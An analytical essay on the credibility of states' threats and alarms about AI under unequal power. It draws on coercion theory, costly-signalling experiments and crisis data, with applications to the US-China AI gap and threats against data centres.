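# How credible are states' warnings about AI threats when their capabilities are unequal?

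## What counts as a warning about AI, and which inequalities matter

Some warnings that states give about artificial intelligence (AI) announce harm that the sender means to inflict, such as "if you strike our power plants, we will destroy that data centre." Others describe a danger that the sender does not promise to cause, such as "this technology may escape everyone's control." To decide whether to believe the first kind, a government has to judge whether the sender has the weapons and would use them. For the second kind, the sender's weapons are irrelevant, and the government has to judge whether the claim is true and whether the sender has some other reason for making it.

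"Warning" here means any message from one state to another that harm will or may follow, including both threats and claims about danger.

### Threats, assurances and alarms

In a deterrent threat, the sender threatens harm if the other side takes a named action. President Barack Obama made one in 2012, when he declared that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line, meaning a limit that should bring a response if crossed. In a compellent threat, the sender threatens harm unless the other side changes what it is doing. President George W. Bush made one in March 2003, when he gave Saddam Hussein and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018), an article on the ethics of such threats, discusses both episodes and notes that the United Nations Charter forbids the threat of force as well as its use.

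The economist Thomas Schelling coined the word "compellence" in "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, and explained why it is harder than deterrence. A driver can deter others by parking across a road, which leaves oncoming drivers to decide whether to collide. To compel the parked car to move, an oncoming driver has to build up so much speed that only the parked driver can prevent the crash. Deterrence can also wait indefinitely, but compellence needs a deadline and a clear statement of how much compliance is enough. "Stop where you are" is simple, while "go back" raises the question of how far. A threat to retaliate for an attack on a data centre is deterrence, whereas a demand that a rival halt a training run already in progress is compellence, even if the sender calls it deterrence. Such a demand has all the difficulties Schelling describes, because the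 sender has to settle which runs must stop, by when, and how anyone would know that they had.

Both kinds of threat need an assurance, a promise not to harm the other side if it complies. "One more step and I shoot" deters only because it implies "And if you stop I won't." A target that expects to be attacked anyway has no reason to hold back, and Schelling points out that it may hurry to strike first. In deterrence, each day without an attack confirms the promise. A state that gives in to a compellent threat has no such record and must trust that a second demand will not follow. Lonergan (2025) argues in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that handing decisions to autonomous systems may make a threat more credible but weakens the assurance, because the adversary may doubt that anyone can call the system off.

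Unequal states may disagree about whether a message is a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains the usual test, which is that a threat would leave the receiver worse off than some baseline and an offer would not. But the two states may choose different baselines. Suppose a state that controls the best AI chips proposes to sell them to a rival if the rival accepts inspections. This is an offer if the baseline is the present, in which the rival gets no chips. But if the rival believes it has a right to buy the chips on the open market, it will see the proposal as a threat to keep it cut off unless it submits to inspection.

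An alarm is a warning about a danger that the sender does not threaten to cause. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint alarm about frontier AI (the most advanced systems). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the alliance's statement that systems able to cripple governments and businesses were close: "The timeline is not years, it is months." A sceptical government would ask to see the evidence, and might wonder who gains if others act on it. It would not need to judge whether the alliance would follow through, as it would with a threat.

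### The narrower meaning of "warning"

Bargaining theorists use the word more strictly. For Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a threat is a statement that you will do something you would "manifestly prefer not to do" if the occasion arose. Telling a trespasser that you will shoot him is a threat, but telling him that you will call the police is only a warning, since you would have every reason to call. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar distinction in "Coercion" (1969), where a warning reports what will happen anyway and a threat commits the speaker to do what they would otherwise not do. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* borrows an example from Martin Gunderson, in which a dancer warns his partner if he says he will accidentally step on her foot unless she keeps time, but threatens her if he says he will do it on purpose.

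A sender can turn a threat into a warning. Schelling observes that when someone makes a commitment before telling the adversary about it, the commitment changes the incentives and the message is, in effect, a warning. If a government had set up a cyberattack to launch automatically when it lost its own power grid, and then informed its rival, it would be reporting a fact, though one it had created.

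Nozick also saw a gap in Schelling's definition, since someone can make a threat while secretly hoping the target will resist. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* replies that Schelling's point is about what the speaker has to convey, so a convincing show of reluctance to carry out the threat is enough. This saves the definition, but the receiver still has to worry that the reluctance is feigned. A government that already wanted to destroy a rival's data centres could make a demand it expected the rival to refuse, then cite the refusal as grounds for an attack.

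The strict vocabulary is more useful for analyzing the parts of a message than for classifying whole messages, because governments mix the types. For example, a state capable of sabotage might declare that a rival's pursuit of superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability in all strategically important fields) endangers everyone. That declaration is an alarm, but the rival would be wise to treat it as a threat too.

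### Ability, resolve and honesty

Credibility is the receiver's belief that the sender will carry out a threat or promise, or that an alarm is true. On Nozick's account, coercion occurs only if the person who hears the claim finds it credible. The receiver makes three separate judgements in deciding whether a claim is credible.

The state receiving a warning must first judge whether the sender can carry it out, and this is unusually hard with AI. Lonergan describes AI as a general-purpose technology that works through other capabilities, such as drones, intelligence analysis and hacking, which makes it closer to electricity than to a nuclear weapon. AI's workings are opaque and its owners have reasons for secrecy, so a state cannot easily demonstrate it. A state can parade a missile and still use it later, but a government that proves its skill by revealing a software flaw its AI found would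 probably lose the use of that flaw, because the other side would repair it.

Resolve is a state's willingness to carry out a threat despite the harm to itself. In a passage of *Arms and Influence* that the blog Isegoria reprinted in *Nations have been known to bluff* (2026), Schelling remarks that no one seems to doubt that federal troops are available to defend California, but that Frenchmen do doubt whether American troops can be counted on to defend France, though the army is the same in both cases. States try to reduce such doubts with costly signals, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines as statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it backs down.

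Honesty matters for every type of message, but each type involves a different lie. A bluff misstates the sender's own intentions, which outsiders can only infer, while a false alarm misstates something about the world, which a receiver with good laboratories may be able to check. Anderson's *On the Immorality of Threatening* argues that a credible bluff is likely to be morally worse than a false alarm. The two are harder to compare as evidence, because a state can warn of an AI danger in good faith and be mistaken.

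### Three inequalities that need not coincide

A state may be weaker than another in AI capability, overall military power or the power to hurt. The AI capability gap is the difference between two states in AI models, computing power and the military use of both. Overall military power is the capacity to win an armed conflict. The power to hurt is the ability to inflict damage by any means, and a state far behind in AI may still have plenty of it.

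In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling explains why the power to hurt works differently from military strength. One army's strength reduces what the opposing army can achieve, but the power to hurt is not offset in this way. In his words, "Opposing strengths may cancel each other, pain and grief do not." Jewish fighters in Palestine in the late 1940s could not expel the British, but they could cause enough pain and frustration to influence the decision to leave. Nobody doubted that the Soviet Union might destroy Chicago, although nobody believed it could take the city. Strength still affects resolve, because one side's willingness to hurt the other depends on how much the other can hurt it in return, but the side making the threat need not be the stronger one. *The Art of Commitment* gives the example of Hungary in 1956, when Western governments stayed out because they feared the consequences,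 although they did not think the Soviet bloc was stronger or likely to suffer less in a war.

Four countries show how far the three can come apart. The placements are rough judgements, not measurements.

| State | Frontier AI | Overall military power | Power to hurt a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Leads | Strongest | Very large, including nuclear weapons |
| China | Some months behind in models | A great power, strongest near its own coast | Very large, including nuclear weapons |
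| Iran | Far behind | Much weaker than the United States | Considerable within reach of its missiles and drones |
| Canada | Behind the leaders, but allied with one of them | Modest | Small, and hard to imagine in use against its main partners |

In 2026 Iran threatened data centres in the Gulf, while Canada joined others in raising an alarm, even though Canada would rank well above Iran on AI alone. A country's lead in AI can even give a weaker state more to threaten. Lonergan notes that continued progress in AI depends on data centres, energy supplies and advanced chips, all of which an adversary could threaten. The more of these a country builds, the more targets it has, and an adversary does not need advanced AI to attack them.

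### How far apart the United States and China are

The American lead over China is real but small next to the other gaps in the table. In late 2026 it was between four and nine months, by measures expressed in months. The research group Epoch AI, whose index combines many tests, found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. In July CAISI (2026) judged another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, to be probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) at its release, though still behind the American frontier. According to NDTV, Britain's AI Security Institute found that these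 two models matched closed frontier systems released four to seven months earlier, a shorter lag than the six to ten months for most of 2025.

Measuring the gap in percentages gives a different impression. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. China Daily is a state-owned newspaper with an interest in the story, but its figure need not conflict with estimates in months. If the best American model scores 83 on a test and the best Chinese model scores 80, the gap is under 4%, but it is also six months if American models reached 80 half a year ago.

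The trend also does not run in one direction. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that China was closing the gap, while both governments were voicing concern about the technology's risks. By the end of November, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) expected the lag to grow to as much as nine months. Ahmed attributed this to export controls, maturing chip technology and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

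These figures all concern models, which are only one part of the AI capability gap. Chan, an analyst who testified to a US House committee in April 2026, said that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through the economy rather than to reach human-level general intelligence first, and that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI. A country could trail by half a year on public benchmarks and still be level or ahead in military use of AI, which those benchmarks don't measure.

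### The receiver's four questions

A government that receives a warning about AI therefore has three questions to answer, and the three inequalities matter more for some than for others. The first is whether the sender can do what it says. For a threat, this depends on the sender's power to hurt, and on its AI capability only where AI is the weapon. The second is whether the sender would do it. Overall military power matters more here, because a weak state that carries out its threat has to face retaliation. The third is whether the warning is true. This is the main question about an alarm, but many threats also contain a factual claim, such as that the other side is about to build something intolerable, and a receiver may reject the claim while fully believing the threat.

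The remaining question is what the threatening state wants, and a "yes" to the other questions does not answer it. If a state threatens to destroy a data centre if anyone bombs its power plants, the receiver may be certain that it would do so and still not know whether it wants to protect its power supply or is looking for an excuse to attack. Weaker states have long had reason to ask what stronger ones want. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* describes how Western colonial powers sent warships into East Asian ports and threatened to shell populated areas unless the rulers signed treaties. Those threats were entirely credible, and the rulers had good reason to fear what the colonial powers wanted.

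## What makes a threat believable when power is unequal

When colonial powers sent warships into East Asian ports, their targets had little doubt about what was being threatened. Most threats are harder to read, because a government that means to act and one that is bluffing can say the same things. If words alone won concessions, every government would use them and rivals would learn to ignore them. Political scientists call such messages cheap talk. The usual remedy is a costly signal, which works only if a bluffer would lose too much by copying it.

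In experiments, people give some credit to threats that cost nothing to make. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) asked American adults about a country that threatened war over territory at no cost to itself, and 54% thought the threat credible. In Quek's earlier bargaining games, a costless threat deterred 51% of the online players who received one and 56% of players at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A government trying to prevent an attack would still want better odds of success.

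### Four ways of making a threat costly

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways for leaders to show that they mean what they say. They can tie their hands by creating a penalty for backing down later, or sink costs by spending something up front that they can't recover, such as the money it takes to mobilise troops. Quek noticed that these differ both in when the leader incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on carrying out the threat, and named the other two possible combinations. Leaders incur instalment costs in the future whether or not they carry out the threat. They incur reducible costs up front but recover some of them by carrying out the threat.

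CSET's *Decoding Intentions* gives AI examples of all four. The table lists them beside the credibility scores from Quek's experiments, which range from 0 (very unlikely to follow through) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of following through | AI example from CSET | Score at no, low and high cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender avoids the cost | A public commitment to test AI models | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
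| Sunk costs | Now | None | Large investments in testing facilities | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Instalment costs | Later, often in stages | None | Continuing verification of AI systems, or tools to account for chips in data centres | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | Now | The sender recovers some or all of the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can inspect | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

Quek surveyed 1,707 people online in December 2017. Each read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly. A high cost clearly made the threat more credible when the cost was sunk or reducible, and did so less clearly for tied hands. For instalment costs, the difference between no cost and a high cost was small enough to be chance. A low cost raised credibility only when it was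 reducible. People may take a low cost as a sign that the sender is unwilling to bear a higher one.

Comparisons across each row are more reliable than comparisons down the column, because the wording of the survey probably affected the answers. A costless threat scored 4.45 in one version and 3.11 in another. Quek also left out the two countries' names, strength and history to isolate the effect of cost, so the experiment can't show whether a costly signal works differently between unequal states.

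Reducible costs may explain why governments sometimes impress rivals with steps that hardly affect the military balance. Quek gives the example of someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo, and Soviet military intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. The hospital report reached the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, shortly before he proposed a settlement. Both steps would have reduced American losses in a war without helping the United States to win it. A government today might similarly move its own critical computing to protected sites before threatening a rival's data centres.

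Instalment costs make a threat believable only if the receiver believes that the payments will continue. Quek estimates that a NATO nuclear base costs the United States about $260 million a year to maintain, and Washington has kept nuclear weapons in allied countries since the Cold War. A new programme to track AI chips has no such record, and the next government could cancel it.

Most of CSET's examples would support a promise of restraint better than a threat. CSET also points out that private companies lead much of AI development and may not weigh the costs of a signal as their governments do, a difficulty Cold War governments faced less often. If a government threatened to cut a rival off from cloud computing, the rival would want to know whether the companies that own the computers were willing to lose its business.

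### How tying hands turns a bluff into a commitment

Suppose the sender of a threat would lose 15 by carrying it out, mostly through retaliation, and gain 10. Acting would leave it 5 worse off, so the threat is a bluff, and the sender will do nothing if the rival ignores it. Now suppose the sender's leader repeats the threat on television, and backing down would mean losing 8 in authority at home. If the rival still refuses, the sender will prefer to act, because it would lose 5 by acting and 8 by backing down. Any penalty above 5 would have this effect. With a penalty of 3, the sender would still back down, only with more embarrassment.

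Spending the same 8 in other ways gives different results. If the sender spends it on a military parade, the money is gone whether or not it acts, and acting would still leave it a further 5 worse off. The parade can persuade the rival only if the rival infers that a government with little at stake wouldn't have paid for it. If the sender spends the 8 on preparations it would need in a fight anyway, only 7 of the original 15 remains to be spent, and acting then brings a gain of 3. The drawback, as Quek points out, is that the sender doesn't get the 8 back when the rival gives in. A threat made by tying hands costs the sender nothing if it succeeds.

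This is why tying hands is attractive, but it is also dangerous, because the sender in the example ends up carrying out a threat it would have preferred to drop. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, even though the ability to tie hands raises the risk of war. If the rival has also made a public commitment, neither side can easily back down. Handing the decision to a machine, as in the automated nuclear threats that researchers have tested on human subjects, is the most extreme form of tying hands. Just Security's *The Path to War Is Paved with Obscure Intentions* adds that automation could make it harder for states to send and read signals.

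Fearon also found that no leader in the model bluffs with a costly signal, but acknowledged that real leaders sometimes seem to. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, offers a possible reason. Mobilising troops sinks costs, but it also ties hands, because it improves the odds of winning and so makes fighting more attractive. Some bluffing is possible in a model that includes both effects.

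The penalty of 8 in the example is an audience cost, which people at home impose on a leader who backs down. If audience costs matter much, and voters impose them more effectively than other audiences do, democracies should make the most effective threats. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collected 210 compellent threats of military force. Democracies obtained full compliance 40.0% of the time and other governments 42.1%. Quek cites research suggesting that autocrats face audience costs too, so this comparison might hide a real effect of those costs. But Quek also cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who studied a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them.

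Threats have succeeded more often when backed by visible military preparation. In Sechser's data, they succeeded in 81 of 162 cases where the challenger mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres, and in 6 of 48 where it did not. Governments may mobilise mainly when they care enough to fight anyway, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the signal. Still, a government that wanted a rival to believe a threat about AI would have more reason to prepare visibly for the consequences than to rely on a speech.

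### Goliath's curse

In the same 210 cases, challengers that spent more on their armed forces than their targets succeeded less often (59 of 163 cases, or 36.2%) than challengers that spent less (28 of 47, or 59.6%). Nuclear-armed challengers facing non-nuclear targets succeeded in only 6 of 33 cases. Sechser notes, however, that several studies of deterrence found that stronger states make more effective threats, and that another study found that states with nuclear superiority tend to win crises. If strength is a handicap, it may be one only for compellent threats.

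*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) explains the pattern by what a target loses when it gives in. Besides the thing demanded, the target loses some of its reputation for standing firm, and a challenger that has succeeded once may make further demands. A challenger that understood this could compensate for it by demanding less or offering something in return, and the target would then comply. But Sechser argues that military strength creates information problems that make a challenger more likely to underestimate the target's loss of reputation and so compensate too little.

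The prospect of further demands can lead a target to resist a threat it would otherwise give in to. Suppose the target would lose 10 by giving in, and 40 if it resisted and the challenger carried out its threat. Its expected loss from resisting is 40 multiplied by the chance of punishment, so it gives in if it thinks punishment is more than 25% likely. If giving in would also invite later demands worth another 10, the target would lose 20 by giving in, and the threshold would rise to 50%.

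Now suppose the target puts the chance of punishment at 40%. The threat would work if the target expected no further demands, but it fails because the target expects more. The challenger could make the threat sound fiercer or offer a side payment worth 5, which would lower the threshold for compliance to 37.5%. But a challenger that doesn't know how much the target fears future demands won't see the need for the payment.

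A strong challenger is more likely than a weak one to misjudge the target's loss. A challenger that could barely manage one confrontation is unlikely to return for a second, so the target's loss is close to 10 and there is little to misjudge. A much stronger challenger could return many times, and how much that worries the target depends on what the target believes about the challenger's plans. The challenger can't observe those beliefs. It may know that it wants only one thing and assume that the target knows this too.

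A threat can fail to avoid a war even when it is true and the side making it is far stronger. Sechser's main example in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* is the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939. Sechser recounts that Joseph Stalin feared a German attack on Leningrad through Finland and demanded a naval base, a new border, anchorage rights and several islands. Soviet negotiators tried to find Finland's limit by pointing at a map and asking about one island after another. Stalin, who believed the Finns would not dare to resist, moderated his demands only slightly. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. After more than three months of fighting, Finland gave up more territory than Stalin had first asked for, while perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died.

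That book chapter also contains a bargaining model in which a challenger's strength causes its threats to fail without any misjudgement. A challenger and a target dispute something worth 1, and the challenger demands a share x of it. If the target refuses, they fight. The challenger wins everything with probability p, and each side bears a cost of war. A target whose cost is c expects 1 − p − c from fighting and keeps 1 − x by giving in, so it accepts any demand up to p + c. A challenger that knew c would demand exactly p + c and always get it. With more power, it would win larger concessions but would not succeed more often.

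In practice the challenger doesn't know c. The target may be tough, with a low cost of war L, or timid, with a high cost H. Either type would accept a demand of p + L. A demand of p + H is worth more, but a tough target would refuse it. If the challenger's own cost of war is k, the larger demand is better when the probability that the target is tough is below (H − L) / (H + k).

Suppose the target's possible costs, L and H, are 0.1 and 0.2, and the challenger's cost, k, is 0.3. The challenger makes the larger demand only if it thinks the chance that the target is tough is below 20%. If greater strength doubles the target's costs to 0.2 and 0.4 and cuts the challenger's to 0.1, that limit rises to 40%. If every chance of toughness from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the share of threats that fail rises from 2% to 8%. The stronger challenger is still better off, because the gambles that succeed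 bring it more.

Sechser then lets the challenger make a second demand. A timid target will now refuse some first demands it would have accepted in a single encounter, because refusing makes it look tough and keeps the next demand small. The target would be easier to coerce if it could believe a promise to stop after one demand.

Both arguments imply that the low success rate of strong states doesn't show that targets thought their threats were bluffs. A target that refused may have believed the threat and expected worse from giving in, or the challenger may have knowingly asked for more than a tough target would accept.

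### Survival and cheap force as rival explanations

Haun, in *Coercion, Survival, and War*, argues that weak states resist mainly because of what the strong state is demanding now. A much stronger state is likely to win any war, so it tends to demand large concessions. If it demands homeland territory or a change of regime, the weak state or its rulers may not survive if they agree. Even a modest concession can bring down a regime whose domestic opponents are waiting for a sign of weakness.

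Haun counts 30 crises between the United States and much weaker states from 1950 to 2011. Washington chose coercion over conquest in 23 of them, and achieved its core aims, by whatever means, in 20 of the 30. Threats alone failed in 13 of the 19 cases where it tried them. *On Death Ground* (Haun, 2010) covers a larger set of 116 crises between great powers and weak states from 1918 to 2003, and coercion succeeded in just over half. It counts limited force as coercion, as well as threats, which helps explain why coercion did better there than the threats in Sechser's data.

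If the earlier calculation includes survival, and the target would lose 50 by giving in but only 40 from the threatened harm, the target will resist even if it is certain of punishment. A promise to make no further demands would not help, although in Sechser's version it would bring the threshold back down from 50% to 25%.

Haun replies to *Goliath's Curse* that if fear of later demands were the main obstacle, weak states would rarely give in, yet they have done so in most of these crises. Great powers have found ways to make their promises more believable, such as acting in coalitions, bringing other great powers into the talks, and exchanging concessions step by step. This shows that the fear can be overcome, but the need for such methods suggests that it is real. Haun's own explanation has exceptions too. Czechoslovakia gave up homeland territory to Germany, and Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania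 gave it up to the Soviet Union.

The two explanations could lead to different advice about AI. Suppose a leading power demands that a weaker state close its only advanced AI laboratory. Outside guarantees could persuade the weaker government to comply if it sees the laboratory as an ordinary business and fears only what might come next. They probably won't if it thinks its future defence depends on the laboratory.

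Haun also describes threats that the sender hopes will fail. In January 1991, as the deadline for Iraq to leave Kuwait approached, the White House feared that Saddam Hussein would comply and keep his best troops. Haun argues that George W. Bush similarly counted on Iraq to refuse before the invasion of 2003. Such cases lower the success rate of strong states' threats, but we can learn little from them about whether the targets believed the threats.

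In *Cheap Threats* (2016), the political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain offers a different explanation. Since the later Cold War, the United States has reduced the burden of using force by relying on volunteers, contractors, precision weapons, drones, allies and borrowed money. If making and carrying out a threat demands little of a government, it might make the threat even when it has only a slight interest in the matter. The target therefore learns nothing from the threat about how long the United States would persist. Chamberlain reports that American compellent threats succeeded 55% of the time during the Cold War and 25% of the time afterwards.

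In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser doubts both the numbers and the logic. The percentages come from only 19 cases, and the difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.198). Sechser also disputes three of the Cold War successes. There is no evidence that China received the nuclear ultimatum supposedly sent to it in 1953. The agreement North Vietnam accepted after the 1972 bombing was almost identical to one it had accepted three months earlier. And Sechser credits breakdowns and Jordanian resistance with stopping the Syrian tanks that invaded Jordan in 1970. Reclassifying all three cases cuts the Cold War success rate to 27%.

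Haun counts the Syrian case as a success for coercion, so two specialists have reached opposite judgements about the same event. With samples as small as 19, a few such judgements can decide the result, so none of these percentages is strong evidence on its own.

Sechser also objects that if using force really required little sacrifice from the United States, nobody should doubt that it would do so. Chamberlain answers that targets expect a few air strikes but doubt that anything more will follow. Sechser concludes that force still requires too much sacrifice, at least in the kind of ground war that would defeat a stubborn opponent. President Barack Obama said publicly in 2011 that he would not send ground troops to Libya, and Muammar Gaddafi understood this.

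This part of the dispute matters for AI because AI could make cyberattacks and drone strikes even cheaper. Sechser cites the political scientist Amy Zegart, who argues that drones make threats more credible because a state can afford to keep using them. Zegart and Chamberlain may both be right, but about different doubts. Cheap weapons make a threat more believable to a target that is unsure whether any strike will come. But if the target expects the strikes and thinks it can outlast them, it can't judge from their low cost whether the sender would go further.

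### When the threat comes from the weaker side

Nearly all of this evidence concerns strong states threatening weak ones. In Sechser's data, minor powers threatened major powers in only 16 of 242 challenger-target pairs. *The Paradox of Power Asymmetry* (2017) also notes that little research examines when weaker states challenge the strongest. Womack, in *Contra Schelling*, finds the same slant in the theory. Schelling reasoned from the stronger side's position, and in 1966 he could hardly imagine that North Vietnam, a "third-rate adversary", would keep resisting under American bombing.

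The 59.6% success rate of lower-spending challengers doesn't fill this gap. Some of those states may have been only slightly behind their targets. A state that would suffer badly in a war also has reason to make only small demands, and to threaten only when it expects to succeed. The success rate is therefore better evidence of how well such states choose when to threaten than of how a strong target would receive a threat that the weaker state felt forced to make.

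Sechser's data also exclude deterrent threats, which a weaker state has more reason to make. In 1950 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, warned the United States not to cross the 38th parallel into North Korea. American forces crossed anyway, and China entered the war. Sechser's success rates omit this true but unsuccessful warning from a much weaker state because American forces had not yet crossed when Zhou gave it, so China was not demanding a change in the existing situation.

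There are reasons to believe a weak state's threat against a strong one. Making the threat risks provoking the strong state, so by Chamberlain's reasoning a government with little at stake would keep quiet. Haun adds that the weaker side usually has more at stake in an unequal conflict and may be willing to suffer more for it. A weak state's willingness to take that risk can therefore be good evidence of its resolve.

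But resolve can't make up for a lack of ability. In the earlier calculation, a target with 10 at stake gave in to a threatened harm of 40 if it thought punishment more than 25% likely. If a weaker challenger can do only 12 in harm, the target gives in only if it thinks punishment more than 83% likely. If the challenger can do only 8, the target will refuse even if it is certain of punishment.

Retaliation also makes it harder for a weak state to tie its hands. When the sender lost 15 and gained 10 by acting, a penalty of 8 for backing down was enough to make it act. If the rival is strong enough to raise that loss to 60, the penalty has to be more than 50. Few speeches carry a penalty that large, but a regime that expects to be overthrown if it backs down may face one, so a strong state should be slow to assume that such a regime is bluffing.

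The strong state also has to consider other potential challengers. Treisman (2004) models a central power with two local challengers. If the central power has ample resources, fighting the first challenger can be worthwhile because it discourages the second. If its resources are limited, the fight may weaken it so much that the second attacks, and it would have done better to give way to the first. *The Paradox of Power Asymmetry* argues that weak but strongly motivated states may see a leading power's military intervention elsewhere as an opportunity. A strong state might therefore refuse to give in to a threat in peacetime but negotiate over the same threat while fighting another war.

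Being behind in AI weakens a state's threats most when those threats depend on AI. A rival can observe a state's ability to strike data centres with missiles. But if the state threatens them with an AI-run cyberattack, it is claiming skill in a field where the rival believes it is behind, and it has no safe way to prove that skill.

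## Whether a warning from a weaker state is read as less aggressive

A state that is behind in AI and has no safe way to prove its skill might still hope to gain something from its weakness. A stronger rival might take its warning as a sign of fear rather than ambition. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Governments judge how threatening another state is by its capability and its intentions.
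2. A weaker state can do less harm.
3. A weaker state has more reason to fear the stronger one than to attack it.
4. The stronger state will therefore read the weaker one's warning as defensive.

*Goliath's Curse* argues that targets worry about what a strong challenger will demand next. A weak challenger causes less of that worry, which gives some support to the idea that its warnings are read as less aggressive. But the paper explains when targets give in, and a government can give in to a weak state without thinking it friendly.

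### Less dangerous, less hostile or less believable

People who call a weak state's warning "less aggressive" may mean that the state would do little damage, that it would leave the receiver alone if the receiver respected its limit, or that it probably wouldn't act at all. These beliefs can lead the receiver to opposite decisions.

Suppose a government would gain 10 by starting a large AI training run that a rival has warned against. The government should compare that gain with the increase in its expected losses from an attack. This increase is the damage an attack would do multiplied by how much the run raises the chance of one.

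| How the receiver sees the sender | Damage from an attack | Chance of attack if the run goes ahead | Chance of attack if it doesn't | Expected cost of going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive and able to do serious harm | 40 | 60% | 5% | 22 |
| Defensive but less dangerous | 15 | 60% | 5% | About 8 |
| Hostile | 40 | 60% | 50% | 4 |
| Probably bluffing | 40 | 10% | 5% | 2 |

The government holds back only in the first case, where the expected cost exceeds 10. In the third, it believes the rival may well attack whatever the government does, so it gains little from restraint. A weak state therefore benefits if the other government thinks it less hostile, but loses if that government thinks it less dangerous or less believable. According to the four-step argument, weakness has the helpful effect, but it could easily have the harmful ones instead.

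### Weak points in the argument

International relations theory usually defines threat by a state's capability and intent, but this leaves out differences among the people judging it. Two officials may judge the same state differently because one feels more secure, has less time or has more in common with the people sending the message.

A state far behind in AI may still have the power to hurt, so its weakness does not necessarily mean it can do less harm.

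Fear also does not guarantee restraint, because a government that expects to be helpless once its rival has superintelligence has a reason to attack while it still can. An official who understood that fear would judge the warning defensive and also have more reason to believe it.

The last step assumes that officials in the stronger state know what the weaker one fears and accept that the fear is sincere, which may be a lot to expect. Psychologists have found that people with little power pay close attention to those who control what happens to them, while powerful people can rely on stereotypes and first impressions. If governments behave similarly, the stronger state, whose sympathy the argument depends on, is less likely to notice the other's fear.

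### Experiments on power and threat

*Identity, Power, and Threat Perception* (Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero, 2007) reports three laboratory experiments in Spain and the United States that compared realist and constructivist explanations of why groups feel threatened. Participants in a weak military position perceived more threat, as realists expect, and those who shared an identity with the other side perceived less, as constructivists expect. In two of the three experiments, the effect of power depended on identity.

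Alliances and rivalries complicate any comparison between real states. Canada's warnings about AI may sound mild in Washington because Canada is an ally, regardless of its military strength. To isolate the effect of weakness, a researcher would have to compare a weak ally with a strong ally, or a weak rival with a strong rival.

*The Damocles Delusion* (Pomeroy, 2024) found that people saw a neighbour's nuclear programme as more threatening when they imagined leading a much more powerful country. In July 2021, Pomeroy asked 880 adults in Beijing to imagine leading a country whose neighbour would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. All of them read that there was a 10% chance the neighbour would eventually use nuclear weapons against them. Some read that their country was much more powerful and that an attack on the nuclear sites had a 90% chance of stopping the programme. The others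 read that the two countries were similar in power and that an attack had a 10% chance. Participants leading the more powerful country rated the threat 0.25 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and their support for attacking was 0.26 points higher. Both differences are statistically significant but small.

In May 2024 Pomeroy ran a longer version with 1,434 American adults. It added a condition in which the participant's country was much weaker and an attack had only a 5% chance of success. Compared with participants in that condition, those leading the stronger country scored 0.24 points higher on a seven-point question about whether the neighbour probably had aggressive intentions, and 0.15 points higher on whether other nearby countries would soon build nuclear weapons too. Their support for attacking was 1.21 points higher on a ten-point scale.

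Participants leading an equally powerful country did not clearly differ from those leading a weaker one in how threatened they felt. The effect on perceived threat appeared only when participants read that their country was "much more powerful". The leading American and Chinese AI models are months apart, and that lead may not make American officials feel as dominant as those participants did.

Pomeroy argues that feeling powerful makes people rely on intuition, which tends to exaggerate threats. In the American experiment, leaders of the stronger country were more willing to take risky action now to avoid later losses (by 0.96 points), saw the situation as more urgent (0.37) and were more confident in their own judgement (0.45). These differences statistically accounted for the whole effect of power on perceived hostility.

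Someone who reads that an attack has a 90% chance of success has a good reason to favour acting now, even without a gut feeling that they should. The scenarios changed relative power and the odds of a successful attack together, so we can't tell which made the neighbour seem more threatening. People may also describe a country as hostile because they have already decided that attacking it makes sense.

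It is also unclear whether the Beijing data support the explanation. Power had a more positive effect on perceived threat among people who scored higher on a question about whether other countries often have aggressive intentions towards China, and Pomeroy takes this as evidence that powerful people rely on their prior beliefs. Yet in the equal-power group, people who scored higher on that question saw the neighbour as less threatening, the opposite of what one would expect. The scale may be reversed in the analysis, in which case power weakened the influence of prior beliefs.

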